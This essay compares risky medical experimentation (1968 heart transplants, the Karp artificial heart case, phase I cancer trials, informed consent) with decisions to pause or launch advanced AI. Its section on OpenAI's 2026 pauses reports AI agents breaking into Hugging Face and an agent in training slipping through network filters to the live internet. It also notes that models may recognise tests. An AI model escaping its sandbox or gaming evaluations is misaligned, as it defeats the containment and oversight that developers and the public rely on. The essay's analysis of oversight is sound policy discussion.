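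In May 1968, Lower's team in Richmond, Virginia, removed the heart of Bruce Tucker, a Black labourer with a head injury, without having reached his family. His brother sued. In 1972 a jury cleared the surgeons after the judge allowed it to consider brain death. The recipient's agreement to the operation could not resolve the complaint that nobody had asked Tucker's family.

### How the operations stopped

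The sociologist Renée Fox and the historian of science Judith Swazey studied the transplant teams firsthand. In *The Courage to Fail* (1974), they describe what happened after 1968 as a clinical moratorium, a period in which doctors stop, or nearly stop, using a still experimental procedure on patients. A moratorium may last weeks or years. It usually begins when so many patients have died that the doctors doubt they can justify continuing, and the pressure to stop may come from their own distress, from colleagues or from the hospital.

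Fox and Swazey had found the same pattern in an earlier operation. In 1923 Elliott Cutler, a Boston surgeon, operated on a girl with a narrowed heart valve, and she survived for more than four years afterward. Most of his later patients died soon after surgery, and he had given up the operation by the end of the decade. Surgeons did not return to it in earnest until the 1940s, when they had better methods and knew more about the disease.

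Heart transplants also declined without anyone ordering a general halt. Doctors referred fewer patients, families offered fewer hearts, and hospitals became reluctant to give beds and nurses to an operation that so often ended in death. Denton Cooley of Houston, who had transplanted more hearts than anyone else in 1968, lost most of his patients and stopped. The Montreal Heart Institute suspended its programme after a run of deaths. British surgeons performed three transplants, then stopped until 1979.

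Dying patients were still willing to have heart transplants when surgeons stopped performing them. If a competent patient's consent were enough to justify an operation, surgeons would have had no reason to stop. Consent permits a surgeon to operate, but he can still decline. A patient may refuse any operation, but can't require a surgeon to perform one that the surgeon believes will do more harm than good.

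The moratorium was a flawed safeguard. It came only after more than 100 patients had died, and nobody had set out in advance what would trigger or end it. A surgeon could have stopped mainly to protect his reputation. The moratorium also denied transplants to patients who had no other option, some of whom might have done well. But it did keep surgeons from treating each new volunteer as a sufficient reason to try again.

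### What a first operation requires

Waiting for deaths to accumulate is a poor way to find out that a procedure isn't ready. Francis Moore, a Boston surgeon whose department had pioneered kidney transplants, proposed tests to apply before the first operation. He asked whether the laboratory work was good enough, whether the team had the necessary skill in every field involved (he called this "field strength"), and what the hospital's ethical climate was like. He later added that innovators should work in the open and submit their results to public evaluation.

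Barnard's team in Cape Town would have done well on Moore's test of surgical skill and less well on his test of laboratory work. Many later teams were weaker on both counts, since they had skilled heart surgeons but little experience of rejection. Moore's tests are demanding, but they still allow innovation. Work on dogs could not establish how a person would fare, and Moore accepted that someone would eventually have to be first.

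The Board on Medicine of the US National Academy of Sciences, the country's main scientific advisory body, took a similar position early in 1968. It regarded the heart transplant as a scientific exploration and not yet an accepted treatment. It therefore wanted to limit the operation to teams that had extensive laboratory experience and understood rejection as well as surgery. Each team was to write its study plan beforehand, follow the recipient for life and share its results with other teams. Independent physicians were to review the choice of patients and confirm that the donor's condition was hopeless.

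The Board's statement was only advice, and no one had the power to stop surgeons who had their patients' permission. Most of the year's operations came after the statement, many outside the United States, and probably fewer than half the teams met its conditions.

### Haskell Karp's artificial heart

The best record of what a desperate patient was told before such an operation is *Karp v. Cooley* (1974), in which the federal appeals court for Texas set out the testimony at length. In April 1969 Cooley implanted the first fully artificial heart in Haskell Karp, a 47-year-old who had suffered four heart attacks, and Karp's widow and children later sued.

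Cooley first recommended a heart transplant, but Karp refused. He preferred an operation to cut out the damaged muscle and rebuild the heart wall. Cooley and a hospital administrator prepared a consent form specially for him that covered three steps. The surgeons would first attempt the repair. If it failed and death seemed imminent, they could replace his heart with a mechanical one, which would then have to be replaced by a transplant. The form stated that the device had worked in the laboratory but "has not been used to sustain a human being", and that nobody could assure success.

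Surgeons carried out all three steps. Karp was close to death when he reached the operating room on 4 April, and the repair left too little healthy muscle to pump his blood. The artificial heart kept him alive for about 64 hours. He then received a donor's heart and died 32 hours later, mainly of pneumonia, with kidney failure contributing.

Karp's consent form was candid by the standards of 1969, but the witnesses disagreed about nearly everything Cooley had told him in person. Mrs Karp testified that Cooley had described the device as a newer model of the usual heart-lung machine, which would be needed for about 30 minutes while the team prepared a donor heart from a nearby hospital. Cooley testified that he had called it an artificial heart and had warned Karp that no donor was in prospect and that finding one could take hours, days or weeks, or might never happen.

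Cooley had also told Karp that a calf had lived for more than 40 hours on the device. He admitted that they had not discussed how many animals his team had tested, which was seven calves, or whether the device had damaged their bodies. In court, Cooley could not remember what the first or second calf had died of.

Cooley put the chance of dying during the repair at about 30%. A rabbi who visited Karp almost daily recalled him saying that the odds were 70 to 30 against him. The rabbi then corrected this to 80 to 20 against. Karp may have reversed Cooley's figure, he may have been thinking of all three steps together, or the rabbi may have misremembered. On the morning of the operation, the anaesthetist asked Karp whether he understood it, and Karp had no questions. If anyone had asked him to explain the odds in his own words, any confusion might have become clear.

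The trial judge ruled for the surgeons without sending the case to the jury, and the appeals court agreed. Texas law measured disclosure by what a reasonable doctor would have told a patient in the same circumstances, and the family had to prove that standard through medical experts. Nine physicians testified, but none described such a standard. This rule works badly for a first operation because doctors have no custom yet for explaining something new, a problem the Belmont commissioners later recognised.

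The family also had to show that the missing information had made a difference. They had no expert evidence that the device had probably killed Karp, because he had been near death before the operation and again after the repair failed. They also could not prove that he would have refused if he had known more. A dying patient's family will nearly always have trouble proving either point, so the law of that time gave patients less protection against an incomplete explanation the closer they were to death.

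The court treated the claim of unlawful experimentation as ordinary malpractice because it found no evidence that Cooley had any aim other than treatment. It did not rule that the device was ready. Michael DeBakey, Cooley's rival in Houston, headed the laboratory where the device had been developed. He refused to testify as an expert for the family, but he agreed in a deposition that, broadly speaking, using such a device on the basis of a single experiment would not be acceptable.

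An independent review would have addressed that question directly. Time's *Transplants* reported that federal guidelines for publicly funded research required both the patient's informed consent and a review by scientists and physicians at the hospital who were not involved in the experiment. Cooley had not asked for a review. He may have had no time for one once Karp was on the table, but he had been discussing the device with Karp for a week.

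According to The Washington Times (2019), the case became a cautionary tale about when a patient can truly consent and when a procedure is ready to leave the laboratory. Cooley shared his findings at scientific meetings, though it is unclear whether this changed the later development of artificial hearts.

### The team that went on

Shumway's group at Stanford kept performing heart transplants on a small number of carefully chosen patients while nearly everyone else stopped. He had worked on the procedure for nearly a decade before his first patient, in January 1968. That patient lived for only 15 days, and most of the others in that first year died within twelve months. Lower and Barnard also continued on a small scale.

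In the early 1970s the Stanford group began to detect rejection by passing a thin instrument through a vein into the heart and taking a tiny piece of muscle. Doctors could then look for invading white blood cells under a microscope and treat rejection before the heart failed, without giving heavy doses of anti-rejection drugs to patients who did not need them. The share of Stanford's patients who survived at least a year rose from about one in five in 1968 to about two in three by the late 1970s.

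Other hospitals resumed heart transplants because of cyclosporine, a drug that the Swiss company Sandoz developed from a soil fungus. It blocks the activation of the white blood cells that lead the attack on a transplant, and it leaves more of the immune system intact than earlier drugs did. Stanford began using it in heart patients in 1980, and American regulators approved it in 1983. Surgeons in the United States now transplant more than 4,000 hearts a year. About nine in ten recipients survive the first year, and many live for well over a decade.

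Part of this history supports the case for pressing ahead with a dangerous technology. If every team had stopped in 1970, no one would have developed the biopsy on living patients, and hospitals would have had far less experience when cyclosporine arrived. The halt probably also lasted too long in some places, since Stanford's results were good several years before most hospitals resumed. Bostrom worries that a pause could become permanent, and a patient who needed a transplant in 1975 was likely to die before this one ended.

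The rush of 1968 deserves much less of the credit, because most of the teams that joined it contributed little to controlling rejection. Progress came from a group that had prepared for years and studied each patient closely, and from a drug company working on a different part of the problem. Questions about donors aside, Shumway could also continue without endangering anyone who had not agreed to the risk.

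### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

AI companies have begun to halt their own work too. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the halt. Its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence suggested that its forthcoming model, Astra, might be capable of extremely dangerous cyberattacks.

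OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen the isolation of its research systems, attack them in tests and extend its monitoring. It then resumed part of the work, but kept its largest planned training run on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the models behaved as intended. The company reported high costs and long delays, and estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

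The second pause began after an incident on 20 September. An agent in training was supposed to work with a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run and then all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system's security further. Work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company announced this on 23 October and said it had tightened security and barred internet access.

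OpenAI deserves credit for stopping earlier than the surgeons, who withdrew after more than 100 deaths. No one is known to have died in the incidents that led OpenAI to stop. In September it also named a condition for resuming, which no one did for heart transplants.

But the two halts ended for different reasons. Most hospitals waited more than ten years, until doctors could control the rejection that had been killing their patients. OpenAI resumed once it had repaired and tested its security, which was a sensible response to a leak. The nearest thing to rejection in AI is misalignment, which OpenAI described in August as a challenge the whole field still had to address. Better containment reduces the harm a misaligned model can do, but it doesn't make the model's aims safer.

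Competition also works differently in AI than it did in heart surgery. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI's rival Anthropic saw no need to pause its own most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Both companies were preparing to go public, and differing safety policies could put them on different release schedules. A surgeon who stopped doing transplants in 1969 also lost ground to his rivals, but their operations did not put his patients at risk. If one AI company stops and a less careful one continues, everyone remains at risk, including the people at the company that stopped.

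During the September pause, OpenAI proposed something closer to Moore's tests. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power, though the company calls that an aspiration for now. A written argument made in advance is a real improvement on waiting for disaster. But the National Academy's board also wanted independent physicians to check the surgeons' judgement, whereas OpenAI decided for itself when to end both of its pauses.

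The surgeons of 1968 also had a kind of evidence that AI developers may never have. Their patients died one at a time, so a hospital could review the number of deaths after each one and stop operating. If a superintelligent system killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it. Developers would therefore have to stop based on near misses like those of July and September, and people who want to continue can always argue that a near miss shows the safeguards worked.

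## Phase I cancer trials and the patient without alternatives

Before the first patient takes a new cancer drug, researchers write down a rule for when to stop, whereas the heart surgeons of 1968 had no agreed rule. Phase I trials, the first studies of a drug in people, recruit much the same kind of volunteer as the transplant teams did, someone who is dying and has run out of other treatments. But the drugs themselves kill very few of these volunteers, and researchers now have records of tens of thousands of participants.

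### How a trial raises the dose

The main purpose of a phase I trial is to find a dose safe enough to use in larger studies. Many cancer drugs are too toxic to give to healthy people, so even the first human trials enroll cancer patients. Naoko Takebe of the US National Cancer Institute, interviewed by Reynolds in *Changing the Perception of Early-Phase Cancer Clinical Trials*, explains that patients usually have to try the standard treatments first, unless they cannot have them.

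Volunteers can't be too close to death, either, because a patient who dies of cancer in the second week can't show whether the drug was safe. *Clinical outcome and prognostic factors for Asian patients* (Loh, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a life expectancy of more than three months as a typical condition of entry. About 95% of the 414 participants in the Singapore study could still get about and do at least light work.

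Researchers usually set the first dose at a small fraction of the amount that harmed animals, then raise it, most often by the 3+3 rule. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* (Li, Zhou and Yan, 2024) found this rule in about 74% of the trials it reviewed from 2020 to 2022. Three patients take the lowest dose, and doctors watch them for a fixed period for dose-limiting toxicity, meaning side effects that meet a definition of "too severe" written in advance. If none of the three has such a reaction, three new patients take the next dose up. If one does, three more patients take the same dose, and the trial moves up only if none of them reacts. Once two or more patients at one dose have reacted, the researchers stop raising the dose and bring the group at the dose below up to six patients. If no more than one of the six reacts, that dose is called the maximum tolerated dose.

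The rule is easy to follow but imprecise, because each group is so small. Let p be the true probability that a patient has a severe reaction at some dose. The trial moves past that dose if none of the first three patients reacts, or if exactly one does and none of the next three do. The probability of this is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³.

If one patient in ten would react badly to a dose, the trial moves up to the next dose 91% of the time. The figure is 49% if three in ten would react and 17% if half would. Patients are protected mostly because only three to six people receive a dose before anyone decides on the next step.

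Caution also has a drawback for the volunteers. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* points out that if the tolerable dose turns out to be much higher than the first one, many participants will have taken too little of the drug to help them. Statisticians have designed alternatives, the best known of which is the continual reassessment method. Researchers start with an estimated curve relating dose to toxicity, update it after each group of patients, and use it to choose the next dose. Li and colleagues report that such methods treat more patients at the best dose, but that only about 10% of trials use them, partly because doctors are wary of a calculation they can't follow.

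In the United States, a company must submit its trial plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can block the trial or halt it once it is under way. An ethics committee must also approve the plan. Larger trials often have a data safety monitoring board, whose independent experts review the results as they come in and can call for the trial to stop. In small phase I trials, the investigators and the sponsor often do this monitoring themselves. In trials funded by the National Cancer Institute, investigators report every two weeks and the institute audits them regularly.

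The 3+3 rule covers only the search for a dose, but many trials now continue well past that stage. Researchers add an expansion cohort, a further group of patients who all take the chosen dose, to learn more about safety and to see whether tumours shrink. One trial of pembrolizumab expanded to 1,235 patients and led to the drug's approval for melanoma in 3.4 years, compared with the usual nine. Herrero Colomina, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Expansion cohorts in phase 1 oncology trials*, reviewed 479 trials with such cohorts and found a statistical reason for the number of added patients in only 24% of them. They recommend that researchers consider stopping rules for this stage too, so that patients don't keep taking a useless or unsafe drug.

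### What happens to the patients

Reviews of phase I trials mostly report the share of patients the treatment kills and the response rate, which is the share whose tumours disappear or shrink by a set amount.

*Risks and benefits of phase 1 oncology trials, 1991 through 2002* (Horstmann, McCabe and colleagues, 2005) analysed every adult phase I cancer trial that one National Cancer Institute programme sponsored in those years. *Early drug development in solid tumours* (Chihara, Lin and colleagues, 2022) used individual patient records from the same programme for 2000 to 2019, excluding blood and brain cancers. The National Cancer Institute's *Early Phase Clinical Trials Are Significantly Safer* summarises a 2004 review, led by Thomas Roberts of Harvard Medical School, of published single-drug trials. *Risk and surrogate benefit for pediatric Phase I trials in oncology* (Waligora, Bala and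 colleagues, 2018) pooled the results of trials in children published between 2004 and early 2015.

| Review | Trials | Patients | Tumour response | Deaths from treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts, summarised by the National Cancer Institute | 213 | 6,474 | 3.8% | 0.54% |
| Horstmann and colleagues | 460 | 11,935 | 10.6% | 0.49% |
| Chihara and colleagues | 465 | 13,847 | 12.2% | 0.7% |
| Waligora and colleagues (children) | 170 | 4,604 | 10.3% | 2.1% |

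The first two reviews cover the same years but report very different response rates because they include different kinds of trial. Nearly half of the trials in Horstmann's review included a cancer drug that regulators had already approved, and 17.8% of patients in those trials responded. In classic phase I trials, which test a single new chemotherapy drug, 4.4% responded, close to the rate in Roberts's review. Chihara and colleagues later found a similar gap, with response rates of 15.8% for combinations and 3.5% for single drugs.

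In Chihara's data, response rates rose from 9.6% in 2000–05 to 18.0% in 2013–19, while the death rate from treatment stayed about the same. Response rates improved clearly in melanoma and in breast, kidney and bladder cancer, but not in pancreatic or colon cancer. Herrero Colomina and colleagues report average response rates of 20.2% in solid tumours and 46.8% in blood cancers for trials published from 2019 to 2023. Those trials had all gone on to an expansion cohort, so the figures leave out drugs that researchers dropped earlier.

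In adults, then, the drug kills roughly one participant in 150 or 200. A smaller recent analysis, *Outcomes Among Racial and Ethnic Minority Patients With Advanced Cancers*, puts the figure at 0.9%. The children's rate looks higher, but only 70 of the 170 trials reported whether any patients died from side effects. Those 70 trials recorded 37 deaths among 1,838 patients. If the other trials had none, the rate for all 4,604 children would be 0.8%.

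Most participants nevertheless soon die of their cancer. Of the 1,111 patients in Chihara's study who died while on a trial, investigators attributed only 93 deaths, about one in 12, to the treatment. In Singapore, 17.4% of participants died within 90 days, although most trials were supposed to admit only people who would live longer than that. Half had died by about ten months. Treatment caused very few of the deaths. In a recent trial of the experimental drug elimusertib, eight of 15 patients had died by the time the researchers analysed their data, six of them from the growth of their cancer and none from the treatment. One woman with ovarian cancer had responded, according to *The ATR Inhibitor Elimusertib in Combination with Cisplatin*.

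Mortality in phase I cancer trials is therefore high because of the disease, so it doesn't prove that patients accept terrible odds from an experiment. Boyd Rush and Louis Washkansky took a far larger risk from the procedure itself than a typical cancer volunteer takes from a trial drug.

The death rate has two weaknesses. The investigators themselves decided whether the drug caused a death, which is hard to judge when the patient was already very ill. Also, the least is known about a drug when it is first given to people, but the National Cancer Institute's data include few of these first trials because companies run most of them.

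The benefit is harder to measure than the harm, because a shrunken tumour doesn't always mean a longer life and most phase I trials have no comparison group. One alternative measure is the share of participants who received a drug that was later approved, at the right dose and for the right cancer. AusDoc's *Slim chance participants in phase 1 cancer trials will benefit* reports that a review of 1,000 trials put this share at 1.2%. The drugs themselves have a better chance of success. *A cross-sectional study on the first-in-human trials of anticancer drugs* found that regulators had approved 27, or about 10%, of the 261 cancer drugs that researchers first gave to people in the United States between 2007 and 2017. But a patient may receive a successful drug at an ineffective dose, or for a cancer it can't treat.

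Researchers disagree about what such figures justify. Takebe thinks doctors underrate phase I trials and should tell more patients about them. Jonathan Kimmelman, a bioethicist at McGill University, argues in Healio's *1 in 6 patients in phase 2 cancer trials receive therapies* (2025) that scientific value, rather than the hope of treatment, justifies the risk of a phase I trial. If Kimmelman is right, volunteers mostly help later patients, whatever they hope for themselves.

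### Whether desperation widens what a person may accept

A dying patient who can't get into a trial may still want the drug. The Abigail Alliance, a group that campaigns for such patients, sued the FDA for access to drugs that had passed phase I but had not yet been shown to work. In 2006 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that terminally ill patients with no approved treatment left had a fundamental right to such drugs. The full court reversed that ruling in August 2007 by eight votes to two, as FDA Law Blog's *D.C. Circuit Court Rules in Abigail Alliance Case* (2007) reports.

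In *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2007), Judge Griffith's majority opinion found no right of access to developmental drugs "deeply rooted in this Nation's history and tradition". Because there was no fundamental right, the government needed only a reasonable ground for restricting access. Griffith found one in protecting patients, "including the terminally ill", from drugs that might be unsafe (quoted by the legal blog InsureReinsure). SCOTUSblog reported that the dissenters saw "a right to save one's life" at stake.

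The right to save one's life that the dissenters invoked is worth little if the drug can't save it, and about nine in ten of the drugs in the American sample had not won approval. A defender of access can answer that the patient should decide whether to take even a 10% chance. The ruling didn't settle that argument, because it concerned only what the Constitution guarantees and left Congress free to allow broader access.

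The Right to Try Act of 2018 lets people with life-threatening illnesses take, without the FDA's permission, an unapproved drug that has completed phase I, if they have exhausted the approved treatments and cannot join a trial. An older route, expanded access, also provides such drugs outside trials but requires the agency's permission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try*. Under the 2018 law a company may still refuse to supply the drug, and RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, notes that patients cannot use the law to get a drug whose trials the FDA has put on hold. The agency's yearly summaries have so far listed only 21 drugs, and they don't count patients.

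The small number suggests that the agency's permission was seldom the main obstacle. Like the surgeons who stopped transplanting hearts, a drug company can decline a willing patient. It may have little of the drug to spare, or worry that a death outside the trial will damage the drug's prospects.

Some states have gone further. *More than one and less than many* (Birko and Zawati, 2026) describes a 2024 Utah law that lets health workers give unapproved stem cell treatments after a written notice, and a similar law in Nevada. Legislators first defended this kind of permission by pointing to patients with nothing to lose, but neither law is limited to the dying, and both cover people who could be made much worse off. Birko and Zawati found nothing in the ethical literature they reviewed to suggest that greater uncertainty about a treatment justifies weaker consent.

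*Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* (Pearce, 2026) argues that terminally ill patients should set their own limit on risk. Joshua Pearce, an engineering professor at Western University in Ontario, objects that ethics committee members do not have the disease and will not die if the research is late. Under his proposal, the committee would make sure that patients had full and clear information, but it could no longer reject a trial for being too risky. He would keep safety monitoring boards, with patients on them, to stop trials that prove dangerous.

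Pearce also argues that the usual standard of proof is too strict for fatal diseases. Regulators normally accept at most a 2.5% chance of mistaking a useless drug for a useful one. He cites an analysis of pancreatic cancer that weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of withholding a good one, and put the best threshold at 24% to 28%. This is a serious argument for lowering the standard of evidence when patients are desperate, but it concerns drug approval, which ethics committees don't decide. Much of Pearce's evidence that delay causes deaths has the same weakness, since it comes from studies of slow approval.

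Two critics replied, and Pearce answered them in July in *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"*. According to Pearce, Min-Fu Tsan denied that ethics review causes delay and said that the Right to Try Act already gives patients enough access. Pearce has the stronger argument on both points. In one study he cites, a faster procedure cut ethics review from 63 days to 18.8, so some of the delay was clearly avoidable. But that result is a reason to make committees faster, not to take away their power to refuse.

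Robert Steel's objections are harder to answer. He thinks some paternalism is acceptable, and he worries that easy access to a drug outside a trial would affect other people, because researchers may take longer to find out whether the drug works and someone has to pay for it. Pearce replies that he wants access through trials, with companies bearing the early costs. Steel isn't a strict protectionist, though. *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)* quotes his view that even a study with a very bad balance of risks can treat its participants acceptably, if its aims and its way of choosing participants fit what they value.

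Both men accept that a dying person can reasonably take a risk that would be foolish for someone healthy, because he has less to lose. But desperation doesn't make the drug better or the information about it more reliable. In his reply to Steel, Pearce limits his proposal to giving patients power over "their own risks", so his argument from autonomy doesn't give a dying man authority over risks to other people.

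### One launch for the old and the young

In his surgery analogy, Bostrom compares humanity to a patient without alternatives. The comparison holds in one respect, because everyone alive will die. But half the trial participants in Singapore died within about ten months, whereas less than 1% of the world's population dies in a year. Most people would not qualify for a phase I cancer trial because they are not terminally ill.

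The difference matters because a risk that suits a person near death may not suit one with decades ahead. Suppose that a successful launch of superintelligence would give everyone 20 more years of life, while a failed one would kill everyone immediately. Let x be the probability of failure and L the number of years a person has left without the launch. With the launch, that person can expect (1 − x) × (L + 20) years, so they gain on average if

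x < 20/(L + 20).

For a woman with 6 years left, the limit is 20/26, or 77%. For a man with 60 years left, it is 20/80, or 25%. Accepting a 50% risk would raise her expected remaining life from 6 years to 13 but lower his from 60 to 40. Even if they agreed on every fact and cared only about living as long as possible, she would accept that risk and he would refuse it, and neither would be making a mistake.

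In a cancer trial, each of them can choose separately. She can enrol while he stays at home, and if the drug turns out well, he can take it years later, when doctors know much more about it. A decision to launch an AI system applies to them both. Adding up the years of life gained and lost would not settle their disagreement fairly either. She gains 7 years and he loses 20, so in a population with three people like her for every one like him, the total would rise even though the young would lose a third of their expected lives.

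Bostrom's defenders can reasonably reply that 20 years is far too little. If success added 1,360 years, as it does for the average person in Bostrom's simplest model, the limits would be 1,360/1,366 for her and 1,360/1,420 for him, or 99.6% and 96%. Both would then want the launch at a 50% risk. As the gain grows, both limits approach 100%, and the years each person already has hardly matter.

This works only if people value a distant century as much as the next decade. At Bostrom's 3% discount rate, even an endless life is worth only about 33 years today. Her 6 years are worth about 5.5 and his 60 about 28, so the limits move apart again, to 84% for her and 17% for him. His limit is low because his 60 years already hold most of the value that even an endless life would have for him.

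Huge gains also don't settle when to launch. Suppose that success adds 1,360 years, that the risk is 50% today, and that ten years of safety research would bring it down to 10%. If the launch goes ahead now, he can expect 710 years. If everyone waits, and he lives through the ten years as expected, he can expect

10 + 0.9 × (50 + 1,360) = 1,279.

She would expect 683 more years of life from a launch today, but only 6 if everyone waits. The larger the prize, the more each of them has at stake in the launch date. In this example she really is the patient without alternatives. He can wait, and many more people are in his position than in hers.

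### Raising the dose of AI

AI developers also release models in stages. In 2019 OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, to watch for misuse before publishing each larger version. Companies now commonly test a new model internally, then release it to a limited group, and then to the public. If something goes wrong at an early stage, fewer people are exposed, and the developer can fix the problem or withdraw the model. For harms that show up early and in small numbers, such as fraud or bad medical advice, staged release should work about as well as it does for drugs.

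It works less well for the danger that the surgery analogy is about. Doses are measured in milligrams and larger ones are usually more toxic, so researchers know which direction adds risk and can move in small steps. AI developers can choose how much computing power to use, but they don't know exactly what a larger model will be able to do until they have trained it. A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested, which a patient's liver can't do.

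Under the 3+3 rule, researchers also find the dose limit by exceeding it. They learn that a dose is too high when two patients have severe reactions, and most of those patients recover. Developers of superintelligence would have to stop at a near miss instead, so they would need to agree beforehand on what counts as one, much as researchers define toxicity before a trial begins.

A run of good results can't rule out a rare disaster. A typical trial in Chihara's study had 24 patients. If none of them dies from the drug, the true death rate could still be as high as 12% by the usual 95% standard, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance of seeing no deaths. To rule out a death rate above 1%, researchers would need about 300 patients without a death. They know the average risk is below 1% only because they have pooled thousands of cases. Frontier AI has had far fewer major releases than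 that, and each new model differs from the one before, so past successes are weaker evidence of safety than repeated safe doses of the same drug.

This is one reason for interest in the safety cases that OpenAI proposed in September. A developer would have to explain why its system will not cause a disaster in the setting where it will run, rather than count past successes. The developer might argue that the model isn't capable of causing a disaster, that the controls around it would hold even if it tried, or that its aims can be trusted. Each claim would need evidence, and critics could challenge any of them. The first claim gets harder to make as models improve. The third would be the most valuable for a superintelligence but is currently the hardest to support.

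A safety case resembles the plan that a drug company writes before a phase I trial, with its animal results, starting dose and rule for stopping. The FDA and an ethics committee review the drug company's plan, and either can reject it. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power can also reject an operator's argument. AI companies, however, mostly judge their own safety cases. Outside evaluators test some models before release, but usually at the developer's invitation, and they generally can't block the release.

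Pearce complains that ethics committee members don't share the patient's danger. That complaint wouldn't apply to a committee reviewing superintelligence, since its members would die with everyone else if they approved a bad launch. The developers would die too, but their investors, competitors and years of work also give them reasons to approve it. Medicine doesn't let a drug company be the final judge of its own first trial, even when the only people at risk are two dozen volunteers who have agreed to it.

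## What trial patients believe they have agreed to

Everyone who joins a phase I trial first signs a consent form, but the signature does not show what the patient thought the trial was for. When researchers ask, many patients describe the experiment as if it were treatment.

### "I hope it isn't by chance"

In the early 1980s, the psychiatrists Paul Appelbaum and Loren Roth and their colleague Charles Lidz interviewed people who had joined psychiatric drug trials and noticed a problem, which they named the therapeutic misconception in 1982. Lidz and Appelbaum later described it in *The therapeutic misconception* as a failure to appreciate how the demands of research differ from those of ordinary treatment.

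Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Misconception* recounts one of the interviews. A college-educated 25-year-old woman had joined a trial that compared two drugs and a placebo for borderline personality disorder. She knew that the researchers wanted to find out which treatment worked best. Without prompting, she described the three groups and explained that assignment would be random and that neither she nor her doctors would know which pill she was taking. When the interviewer asked how her own medication would be selected, she said she had no idea and added, "I hope it isn't by chance." She thought each person would probably get the medication they needed. Asked what "random" meant, she correctly described a lottery, then wondered aloud whether this trial was using one and decided that it wasn't.

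She knew the facts about the trial and would have passed most written tests on them, but she didn't apply them to herself. Patients have usually spent years seeing doctors who choose treatments to help them, and they interpret what they hear about a trial in light of that experience.

The error matters because a trial limits what doctors can do for a patient. In ordinary care, doctors can lower a dose that is too strong or add a second medicine they think would help. In a trial, the study plan often forbids both. It may also require extra scans, blood tests or biopsies that don't benefit the patient.

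In 1987 Appelbaum, Roth and their colleagues reported on 88 people in psychiatric research. Sixty per cent did not know that chance decided who got which treatment, and 44% did not realise that they might get a placebo. Half thought that doctors would adjust the dose to their needs. Some researchers replied that one should expect confusion from psychiatric patients, but later studies found the same beliefs in trials for many other conditions. In 2012 Appelbaum, Lidz and others tested a ten-item questionnaire on participants in trials at four medical centres. About half showed the misconception in some form. The most common form, in 35%, was the belief that a researcher's most important task is to make sure the study helps the people in it.

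Appelbaum thinks investigators rarely or never deceive people on purpose. But they give trials names such as BEST, MAGIC and MIRACL, and they avoid the word "experiment" when describing a trial to a patient.

### Mark, Susan and Thomas

Ethicists came to use "therapeutic misconception" for almost any mistake a trial participant could make. *Misunderstanding in Clinical Research* (Horng and Grady, 2003) used three imaginary patients to distinguish three states of mind. All three patients have advanced colon cancer and want to join the same phase I trial, in which about 5% of participants can expect to benefit.

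Mark has the therapeutic misconception because he believes that the trial will show how well the drug shrinks his tumour and that the doctors running it have his best interests in mind. Susan knows that researchers are looking for the highest safe dose and that her own dose might be too low to help or high enough to harm her, but she puts her chance of benefit at about 30% and calls the trial low-risk, an error Horng and Grady named therapeutic misestimation. Thomas, who knows both the purpose and the odds and hopes to be among the 5% who benefit, is merely optimistic.

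Mark's consent is the most doubtful because he misunderstands what he has agreed to. He thinks it is treatment, but the researchers will raise doses on a schedule that takes no account of what would suit him best. Horng and Grady would sometimes tolerate this error if efforts to correct it had failed. A patient in a late-stage trial of two similar drugs may get much the same care as he would outside it and may have a good chance of benefiting, but neither is usually true in a phase I trial.

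Susan's error is less serious in principle, since she knows what kind of thing she is joining. Whether it undermines her consent depends on how large it is and how much the outcome matters to her. A cellist who thinks a drug carries a 10% risk of deafness, when the real figure is 90%, has not made a meaningful choice. Horng and Grady suggest that Susan's mistake might be small enough to accept, though she has overestimated her chances sixfold. The error doesn't affect her decision if she would join at 5% anyway, but it could be the whole reason for that decision if she is giving up good weeks at home for weekly hospital visits. An ethics committee can't tell which is true from the number alone, so it would have to ask her whether she would still join at 5%.

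According to Horng and Grady, Thomas's hope never invalidates consent, but later research complicates this. *Unrealistic Optimism in Early-Phase Oncology Trials* describes a bias in which people think they are more likely to have good outcomes than others in the same position. The researchers surveyed cancer patients in early trials around New York City. According to The ASCO Post's *Unrealistic Optimism Poses Ethical Challenges*, most said they understood that the trial was meant to gain knowledge, not to treat them, yet a significant number still showed this bias. Thomas may therefore know that one patient in 20 benefits and still reason as if his own odds were better. If he expects to be that patient, rather than harmlessly hoping to be, he is making another form of Susan's mistake.

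### What cancer patients expect

In 1999 researchers in Boston sent a questionnaire to 287 cancer patients who had just joined a trial, and 207 replied. Ninety per cent were satisfied with the consent process, and nearly half had talked with their doctors for an hour or more. But only 30% disagreed with the statement that their treatment had been proven the best for their type of cancer, while 29% agreed and 40% were unsure. Of 50 phase I patients, 22 knew that their trial involved raising the dose to look for toxic effects. Patients rated their own understanding highly, but those ratings were only weakly related to how much they knew.

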